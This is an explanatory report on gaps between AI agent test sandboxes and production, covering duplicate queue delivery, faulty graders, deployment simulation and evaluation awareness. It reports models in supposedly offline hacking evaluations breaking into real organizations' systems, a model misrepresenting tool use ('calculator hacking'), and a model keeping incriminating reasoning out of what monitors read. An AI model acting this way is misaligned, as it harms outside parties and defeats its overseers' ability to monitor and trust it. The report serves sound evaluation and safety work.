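Realistic timing is harder to reproduce than the events themselves. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that wait for something to happen, acknowledges that future versions may need event times sampled from real systems. Filling a queue with generated records, as Abnormal AI does, can show that an agent handles each type of message, but the queue won't contain a Monday-morning rush unless someone adds one. The retailer could replay the arrival times from its own logs with invented tickets, which would preserve the rush without copying customers' messages.

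There is much less evidence on queues than on memory. Gaia2 and the other benchmarks described here run one scenario at a time and don't measure what happens when several workers compete for the same tickets. The case for testing backlogs, priorities and repeated delivery rests mainly on how queues work. From that, testers can identify possible failures but not how often agents commit them.

### When two workers get the same ticket

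Many queues are designed to deliver each task at least once, so they sometimes deliver it twice. When a worker takes a task, the queue hides it from the others for a set time. The worker confirms when it has finished, and the queue deletes the task. If the confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the queue treats the worker as failed and gives the task to another.

When a queue delivers a ticket a second time, the first worker may have crashed after paying the customer but before confirming, or it may still be working slowly. A model update that makes the agent take longer to process each ticket could therefore increase the number of repeated tickets even if the queue hasn't changed.

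If the invented retailer's queue delivers 0.5% of its tickets twice, the number at risk is:

3,000 tickets × 0.005 = 15 tickets a day

At worst, this would mean 15 double refunds a day on top of the 30 wrong refunds expected from the original test. The actual number depends on timing. If the second worker starts after the first refund appears in the order record, it will find the refund and stop, provided it checks carefully. If both check before either has paid, both will see an unrefunded order and may pay. Better judgment in the model would not reliably prevent this, since each worker acts sensibly on what it can see.

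As with timeouts, the dependable fix is an idempotency key, which stops the payment service from paying twice. Both workers must send the same key. If each creates a random one, the service will treat the requests as two separate refunds. The retailer's software could build the key from the ticket and item numbers, and the payment service would have to store it for longer than the queue might take to deliver the ticket again.

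At the production rate, only about 2 of the 400 test tickets would arrive twice. The retailer would learn more by delivering every ticket twice, sometimes both copies at once and sometimes the second after the first worker had finished, and counting the payments. It should also check the memory store, because two workers handling the same ticket can each leave a note. At 15 such tickets a day, there could be 1,350 duplicate notes after 90 days. Even if every customer got the right amount, the agent might later mistake one honest claim for two and refuse that customer's next one.

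## Test environments that differ from their own description

Every comparison so far has assumed that the invented retailer's description of its test is accurate. If the description is wrong, comparing it with production will mislead readers of the result. In 2026, several AI companies and researchers found that their own tests did not match their descriptions.

### A closed exercise with an open network

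In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched for similar cases in 141,006 of its own runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model got into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents.

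The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. The security company Irregular supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's review in late July, although the first of the six runs was in April.

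In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could get in touch with only two of the three organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on July 29 of a separate case involving an OpenAI model in Irregular's environment. Again, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the network open. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, but here the model already had internet access.

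A false description can also spoil the results of runs that harm nobody. If the network is open, a model can look up help, as Claude Opus 5 did when it downloaded source repositories during Dan and colleagues' coding tests. A score from such a run does not measure what the model can do offline.

### Irregular's account of the cause

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August 2026, attributes the publicly disclosed incidents to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name they believed was fictional, but their background check missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, and the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

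This explanation fits OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's. It fits Anthropic's other two less well, because Anthropic says each incident involved a different scenario, and neither of those two began with a shared name. The cases have the open network in common. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

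Woodward also noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the overlapping name: human oversight, the domain's obscurity, and the fact that a new domain can appear after the test is designed. Irregular proposes to recheck names before each run, which would directly address only the third.

Accounts of the network fault differ too. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies, while OpenAI called it a misconfiguration. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the tests had run without configured isolation controls. He cited time pressure and said Irregular had fixed the problem the same day.

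The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the companies misunderstood each other, they need to agree on a written description of each setup, which Irregular now plans to do with its customers. If they had agreed on isolation and nobody switched it on, someone would have had to test the running system, because a better document would not have helped.

Meta also disclosed a case in August. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it had told the developers in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. At that point, people relying on one of its tests could not tell from its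 public statements whether the results were sound.

### Anthropic's later correction

In September, Anthropic corrected its July account. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

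The second correction concerned why the models had acted as they did. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

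The false prompt made the behavior harder to interpret, because a model told it has no internet access has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. With an accurate prompt, the same actions would have been easier to recognize as reckless.

### When internet access was deliberate

In late July, AISI ran cyber challenges 122 times with the internet deliberately switched on, so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison, in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper, which says the attempts were unsuccessful and, as far as AISI knows, did no real-world harm.

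Here the prompt described the network accurately and named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But according to OpenAI, it did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. Comparing the environment with its description would not have revealed the missing rule.

AISI also found its problem much sooner. Its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The January incident in Irregular's environment had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

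### Tools that return plausible wrong answers

Traffic from an open network may at least show up in someone's logs, but an error inside a sandbox can look exactly like an ordinary result. Voroshilov found four such errors in the simulated asset manager during pilot runs.

When the agent wrote a contact search in a form the sandbox didn't recognize, the agent received an empty list instead of an error and concluded that nobody matched. When it misspelled a field name, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned all 415 records, which the agent took for a filtered list. Every portfolio lookup returned the same believable figures, so the agent couldn't notice its mistakes.

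The fourth error made the agent look safer than it was. The sandbox stored records in the order a script had generated them, and a broad search returned only the fifty that best complied with the rules. An agent that tried to contact ineligible people could not find any. Voroshilov discovered this by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, as no failing test had revealed it.

The first three errors invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45 after finding the fourth. The analysis also contained mistakes. A summary table left out one of the rules being scored, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. The software also counted emails blocked by a safeguard as sent, which reversed the result of an experiment on the safeguards.

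Voroshilov's study now uses a script with fifteen checks, all of which must pass before any run. The checks operate the system instead of inspecting its code. They confirm, for example, that the records are shuffled, that an unknown dataset name causes a visible failure and that blocked emails don't count as contacts.

The invented retailer's test environment could have similar undetected errors. If its order search ignored a mistyped order number and returned the customer's latest order, the agent might refund the wrong purchase. The retailer would count this among the 4 wrong refunds and blame the model.

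### A grader that compared the answer key with itself

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines the grader in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated shop or airline. The grader decides whether an agent succeeded partly by comparing the database the agent left behind with the one a reference solution would produce. To build the reference version, the grader resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version.

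This does no harm in the benchmark's own software, which uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again. Chen's harness, however, scored each run separately after the session ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the harness was comparing that solution with itself. An agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check. Chen attributes the fault to the benchmark's side effect combined with the harness's second reading, and does not claim that scores from the benchmark's own software are inflated.

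Across 4,320 runs, the correction lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. All 1,244 changed verdicts went from pass to fail, and scores fell by 24 to 34 percentage points across the four agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus moved into first, though its 1.2-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max was too small to establish which was better. Even so, a company using the original scores might have chosen a model about 9 points worse than the best one.

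Chen also found that a description can be accurate but leave out a setting that affects the result. One agent sometimes stalled in the shop tests, sending a series of almost empty replies without using any tools. This happened in 9.8% of runs when its policy, tool descriptions and error messages were in English, but in 0.65% when the tool descriptions were in Chinese. Its success rate was 9.6 points higher with the Chinese descriptions. The two sets of runs were done at different times, so a change in the hosted model may explain part of the difference.

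Switching the simulated customer's language from English to Chinese raised the stalling rate from 6.5% to 13.2% in the shop tests but lowered it from 9.7% to 4.3% in the airline tests. A tester therefore can't assume that a language setting will have the same effect on different tasks, and readers need a report to name the language as well as the model and benchmark.

### Checking the running environment

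Testers can find many of these errors by turning each claim in the description into a small check with a known answer. The invented retailer might begin with these:

| Claim in the description | Check | Result if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| The refund limit is $50 | Request $51 on a dummy order with the agent's key | The mock refuses and returns an error |
| The agent cannot reach the live payment service | Try to connect from every machine the agent can use | Every attempt fails |
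| The order search works | Search for a planted order, then repeat the search with a misspelled field name | The planted order, then an error |
| Memory is empty after each ticket | Save a marked note during one ticket and look for it in the next | No note |
| The grader recognizes a correct refund | On a ticket that requires a refund, grade a run that does nothing and one that follows the correct solution | Fail, then pass |

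The first two checks confirm that forbidden actions fail. An agent handling ordinary test tickets may never attempt those actions, so 400 successful tickets are little evidence that the restrictions work. Anthropic lists carefully validating every internet connection before testing as one of the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

The tester has to run these checks from the machines the agent can reach as well as the one where it starts. Anthropic says that machines Claude accessed during the exercises had live internet access, so a check from only the starting machine might have missed the problem. Running the connection check once on a machine known to be online also helps, because a broken check may report "no connection" everywhere.

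A single connection attempt from an affected machine would have exposed the fault before the first run. Reading a sample of transcripts is a poor substitute. A reviewer who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six harmful runs.

The environment also needs checking after the runs, because it can change in the meantime. Someone may register the name of a fictional company, or one task may leave data behind for the next. Chen recommends two checks, either of which would have caught the τ-bench fault: scoring each finished run twice to see whether the verdict changes, and confirming that the database still contains what the agent left there.

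Frequent checks also limit how much work a fault can spoil. Suppose the invented retailer runs its 400-ticket test every night. If it checks the environment once a week, a failed check puts up to 2,800 tickets in doubt. Checking before and after each night's test reduces that to 400.

### Finding affected runs later

Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it had kept the transcripts. It says it originally missed the incident because of its search method, which relied on an AI agent. A log of each run's network connection would have offered another way to find affected runs, but only if the connection had been measured. A log that copied the intended setting, "no internet access", would have marked every affected run as safe.

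Researchers can sometimes use good records to salvage the results as well. Chen could not repeat the 4,320 runs because the provider offered no permanent model versions and no way to reproduce a run exactly. Chen instead replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database and graded the outcomes again. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals. The 137 runs that never used the faulty code also kept their original verdicts, which is good evidence that the replay was accurate.

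Replay works for a faulty grader because the fault changes the verdict after the agent has finished. It would not have saved Voroshilov's 51 invalidated or discarded runs, which had to be done again because wrong responses from the sandbox had already influenced what the agent did next.

### What the checks can miss

Chen tested the grader checks by planting faults in graders for the shop, the airline and an artificial test domain. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that made a detectable difference. They missed the same fault in all three domains, where the grader suppressed its own internal error and the check designed to catch such errors recorded "not applicable". A tester should therefore investigate a "not applicable" result from this check instead of counting it as a pass.

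Chen wrote all the planted faults, so the detection rate of 54 out of 57 does not predict how many unknown faults the checks would find. Chen also could not apply the method to a second benchmark, because outside software could not reconstruct the correct final state of its tasks.

Connection checks are similarly limited to the routes the tester thought to try, and a capable agent may find another. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a flaw that was unknown at the time, so a list of known routes would not have included it.

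Monitoring during the run can help, but some monitors depend on the model's account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Network logs avoid this weakness because they record the connection regardless of how the model explains it.

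An environment that passes every check may still match production poorly. The retailer's payment mock, for example, would pass because it is described as never failing and it never does.

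## Measuring how closely a test matches production

To find out how many wrong refunds its payment mock hides, the invented retailer has to compare what the agent does in the test with what it does in production. Checking the sandbox against its description does not give that number. OpenAI has published the most detailed comparison of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay past conversations with an unreleased model, forecast how often it will misbehave, and check the forecasts after release.

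### Replaying past conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove the current model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
4. Have an AI grader check each new reply for known kinds of misbehavior, and search the replies for new kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
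5. After release, run the same graders on the candidate's real replies and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic because the sample left out business customers, developers using the API, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

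Random sampling keeps the mix of ordinary and unusual requests that users send, which a hand-written test set rarely does. But the method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have responded to it. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measure the gap between two rates with a symmetric factor:

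error factor = max(r₁ ÷ r₂, r₂ ÷ r₁)

A perfect forecast has a factor of 1. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has a factor of 2 whether the true rate turns out to be 20 or 5. The median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work. The results for individual behaviors varied much more, as these four GPT-5.4 forecasts show:

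| Behavior (cases per 100,000 replies) | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It was the largest miss:

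35.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21

OpenAI forecast a rate of 17 cases per million replies and found 352 per million. The forecast was lower than GPT-5.2's rate, which implied that the behavior would become rarer, but its rate tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The same simulation was almost exactly right about one behavior and off by a factor of 21 for another, so no single number can describe its fidelity.

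Knowing whether a problem will get better or worse may be enough for decisions about release. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases, across three releases, in which the true rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

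That difference comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. None of the models had given an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times, so the simulation still looks better, but by less than in the headline figures.

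A simpler forecast is that every rate will stay where it was under the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this forecast, but overall it did not. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average. It trailed the simpler forecast most on fabricated facts, and without that behavior its average would have been slightly better than the forecast's.

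The simulation had a lower error factor for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is of limited use before a release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change.

To its credit, the team reported results that count against its own method. It improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before seeing the outcomes, so the final forecasts were blind but not strictly made in advance. It later found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and correcting them made the simulation look less impressive.

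### Separating environment error from traffic error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from production or because users send different requests after the release. Williams and colleagues separate these causes by rerunning the same model.

To isolate environment error, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations and compared the result with GPT-5.4's real rates. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the environment. To isolate traffic error, they kept GPT-5.4 in the simulation and changed only the source of the conversations, from GPT-5.2's traffic to GPT-5.4's. The two errors multiply:

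forecast ÷ production = (forecast ÷ same-model rerun) × (same-model rerun ÷ production)

Suppose the invented retailer uses last month's tickets to forecast 30 wrong refunds a day for a new version of its agent, then counts 36 a day after release. It reruns the sandbox test on the tickets that arrived after release and gets 24. The environment error is 36 ÷ 24 = 1.5, and the traffic error is 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25. The overall error is only 36 ÷ 30 = 1.2 because the agent made fewer mistakes in the sandbox than in production, but more on the older tickets than on the newer ones. Without the rerun, the retailer would underestimate the environment error.

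In OpenAI's study, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. If the environment had matched production perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and traffic for only a small part. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their simulation generated replies through a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this.

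Small counts can produce a large error factor by chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, therefore shows how far apart two rates could be if the simulation were perfect. For samples of equal size with k₁ and k₂ cases, the error factor would stay below this limit about 90% of the time:

e^(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

If the retailer reran 400 production tickets and found 4 wrong refunds in the sandbox against 8 in production, the error factor would be 2. That is below the limit of about 2.7, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 3,000 tickets and counts of 30 and 60, the factor would still be 2, but the limit would be about 1.4, so the difference would point to a real mismatch. The formula doesn't account for both counts coming from the same tickets, so the true limit may be somewhat lower.

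For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reran GPT-5.5 on its own ChatGPT traffic. For disallowed content, the median error was 1.2, and most errors were within the range of chance. For misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users, the median error was 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance alone. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The fifth step of the method works only if the measuring procedure stays the same from forecast to release.

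OpenAI now compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's. If the sandbox misses the same share of each model's mistakes, the comparison is still fair. In the retailer's case, a fall from 24 wrong refunds to 18 in the sandbox would suggest a 25% drop in production too. That inference would fail if the new version relied more on a tool that the sandbox reproduces badly.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

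Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because a single run may involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and other systems. These have usually changed by the time of the replay, and giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, choosing from runs for which they had a complete copy of the code. The simulator could draw on four sources of information:

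| Source | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The original run | Results for identical calls, a guide to similar ones, and any tool failures that occurred |
| The code as it stood at the time, in a container | Real output from commands that need no network or other outside system |
| A database of past tool calls and responses | Examples of what each tool normally returns |
| Read-only access to network services | What a network request would probably have returned |

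The original run helps less when the new model takes a very different route through the task. It is particularly useful for reproducing failures, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated ending to the same run and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four sources and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

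### What the judge's result can show

A result near 50% means that this judge, with these instructions, could rarely tell the runs apart. It does not prove that the agent behaves the same way in both environments. Suppose the judge had to guess in 99% of pairs but always spotted the simulation in the remaining 1%. It would choose the simulated ending in 0.99 × 50% = 49.5% of pairs, which is the reported figure.

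That 1% could matter a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that about 0.01% of simulated coding runs contained severe misbehavior. Those runs could all be among the few unrealistic ones, and the judge's average would barely change.

Another judge might also do better. GPT-5.4 was judging tool responses written by GPT-5.4, and it may have missed patterns common in its own output. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated run won only 42% of the time. The stronger judge may not fully explain the drop, because the candidate model and the conversations had also changed.

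A judge can also recognize a sandbox from details that don't affect the agent's behavior. If every simulated refund had an order number beginning with "000", a judge would spot the retailer's sandbox immediately, though the agent might treat the orders normally. The judge's reasons are often more useful than its score because each one gives the tester a specific difference to remove or investigate.

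Comparing behavior in the test and in production directly gives better evidence. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 reran its own coding tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehavior were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation predicted more severe misbehavior from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

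OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for severe misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about use by its own staff, not by outside customers, who give the model different work. Some of the drop in flags could also reflect less revealing reasoning instead of better conduct. The monitor looks for misbehavior by reading the model's written reasoning, and according to the card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

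### Evaluation awareness as a sign of mismatch

If a model can tell a test from production, there must be some difference between them for it to detect. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2:

| Sign of awareness | Production | Simulated deployment | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classes the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
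| The model's reasoning mentions that someone is evaluating its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The separate copy recognized traditional evaluations largely from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". It misclassified production traffic mostly when people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

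The close match between simulation and production is encouraging but not surprising. Everything in a simulated conversation except the last reply comes from a real one, so it contains few of the usual clues that it is a test. A low rate of test awareness also does not establish that the environment is faithful. The same method badly underestimated calculator hacking, even though its conversations looked like real traffic.

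The three measures also have blind spots. Asking a model whether a conversation is a test does not reveal whether the model noticed this while answering, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Its written reasoning may not mention it either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models represent test and deployment prompts differently internally, a difference researchers can detect even when the model writes nothing about it.

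### Whether awareness changes behavior

Researchers outside OpenAI have also found that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behavior. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), also titled *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, researchers identified the internal activity associated with test awareness in several open-weight models, then strengthened or weakened it. This had a significant effect on safety, which differed between models. Because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation.

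*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of harmful requests affects compliance. Across 35 open-weight models, average compliance fell from 18.0% with the original wording to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, which fits the idea that models behave better under test. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

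Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant effect, and the models were fairly small. Nayan and colleagues also found that some models that seemed to recognize tests were mainly recognizing the format of the tests. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance at recognizing tests once the researchers varied a prompt's format and purpose separately. A model's ability to recognize tests was only weakly related to most of the changes in its behavior.

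*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, compares runs of hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test with runs in which it did not. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs with such a mention and 39% of those without. The other two open-weight models differed in the same direction. However, obvious danger may make a model more likely to suspect a test, and may also make it more careful whether or not it suspects one. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the right answer might be to refuse, but it carried out the dangerous instruction.

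A tester therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount for awareness. The tester would do better to treat a high rate of awareness as a warning and look for its cause. The invented retailer could mix sandbox and production transcripts, ask a model which are tests and why, and remove the clues it mentions. It could then rerun the same tickets to see whether the number of wrong refunds changes.

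### Shadow running and limited release

In shadow running, a new agent receives a copy of live work while the existing system keeps serving customers. The new agent's actions have no effect outside the test. In a limited release, the new agent does real work for a small share of customers or tasks.

| Method | What is real | What is missing | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past tasks | Customers' responses; current data | Leaks of stored data |
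| Shadow running | Current tasks, arrival times and data | Effects of the agent's own actions; customers' responses | Leaks of live data; real actions if the block fails |
| Limited release | Tasks, tools, customers and consequences | Full workload; most rare failures | Real mistakes, limited to the share released |

For the invented retailer, a shadow agent could read all 3,000 tickets each day and look up current orders, while a simulator answered its refund requests. The shadow agent would face the Monday-morning rush, which a replay might leave out. Like any mock that issues refunds, the simulator would have to keep track of them. Staff could first check the tickets on which the shadow agent and the existing agent disagreed, although this would miss mistakes that both made. If the shadow agent asked a customer for a photo, it would not receive one.

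A limited release fills these gaps but produces evidence slowly. If the retailer gave the new agent 5% of its tickets, the agent would handle 150 a day. At an error rate of 1%, it would issue 1.5 wrong refunds a day, costing at most $750 under the $500 limit. The retailer would need about 15 days to collect the 2,300 tickets needed to reliably detect a doubling of the error rate, whereas shadow running would collect them in a day.

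The small share also creates differences, because an agent handling 150 tickets a day would build up few customer notes and might never have a backlog. The choice of participants matters too. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, but companies that volunteer for early access may not use a model the way ordinary customers do.

According to OpenAI, it also restricted internal use of Astra at first, before letting more employees run it as a coding agent. A monitoring system covered all work in which Astra used tools and alerted people who could stop a task. This kind of release needs a way to stop the agent quickly because its mistakes have real consequences.

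### Rare failures, new tools and private data

Large simulations still miss rare problems. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At the invented retailer, a failure that happened once in 200,000 tickets would occur about every 67 days, often enough to matter if it is expensive. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

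Finding an unfamiliar problem takes more examples than counting a known one. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehavior at roughly 0.003%, or 20 expected cases. This threshold assumes that their automated search finds any problem that appears at least ten times. The only new problem they know of from the period was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before release, but one fairly common example is weak evidence of how well the search works in general. They suggest including a larger share of risky conversations and correcting the estimated rate afterward, alongside tests that try to provoke specific failures.

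Past conversations also contain no requests for tools that did not exist at the time. If the invented retailer gave its agent a new tool for exchanging items, last month's tickets would show how the agent handles refunds but would reveal very little about how it handles exchanges. Users may also change their requests when the tools stay the same. For a typical behavior that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more during one model's time in production than from one model to the next. Changes to prompts and settings may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations, which should resemble future traffic more closely.

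People outside OpenAI usually have no production conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

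WildChat consists of chats with OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' models, and it contains no long agent runs with tools. An outsider could use it to make a forecast, but would still need the developer's production data to check it.

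## Recording the differences

The managers who approve an agent for release may know as little about its test and production environments as an outsider. If the invented retailer's managers see only that the agent made 4 wrong refunds in 400 tickets, they have no reason to suspect that, in the test, the payment service never failed or the refund limit was $50. The testers know both facts, and a written record would let everyone else take them into account.

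### What a usable record contains

Each row of a usable record covers one item, such as the payment service or the refund limit. It gives the item's value in the test and in production, and how someone established each value. It also gives the likely effect of the difference, whether anyone has tested that effect, and which changes would require a new test.

The source of a value matters because a limit copied from a policy document is weaker evidence than a payment the service refused. Hsu and colleagues propose five labels for the source: measured, taken from the deployed configuration, taken from a signed document, attested by a named owner, and absent. If two sources conflict, the record should show both.

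The likely effect has to refer to a particular result, because a higher refund limit, for example, may change the cost of mistakes but not their number. If the effect is unknown, an entry of "unknown" is more useful than a guess.

A record should also include items that match. If the retailer listed only differences and left out the order search, a reader couldn't tell whether anyone had compared the two versions of it.

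Missing runs need an entry too. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reproducibility standard for agent research, audits 50 code repositories and identifies seven ways in which software silently drops or alters results, such as calculating a rate from only the runs that survive. If the retailer's software had discarded every ticket on which the agent crashed, its 1% error rate would describe only the tickets that the agent finished.

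The technical part of a record can be short. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes its benchmark-checking agent in a few lines. The researchers ran the agent in Claude Code version 2.1.96, requested the model as "opus", and recorded that this name referred to Claude Opus 4.7. They also list the tools and state that they turned off permission prompts inside a restricted sandbox and began every task in a new session. The entry is weaker on sampling, because it gives the temperature and token limit only as the product's defaults, and readers would have to look up the actual numbers in that version of the software.

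### The refund agent's record

After the original test, the invented retailer might fill in its record as follows. The source of each value is in parentheses.

| Item | Test | Production | Likely effect on the forecast of 30 wrong refunds a day | Tested? | New test needed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A dated version (configuration) | A name that the provider can repoint (configuration); the version behind it (absent) | Unknown | No | The name leads to a new version, or a daily check of the model's output raises an alarm |
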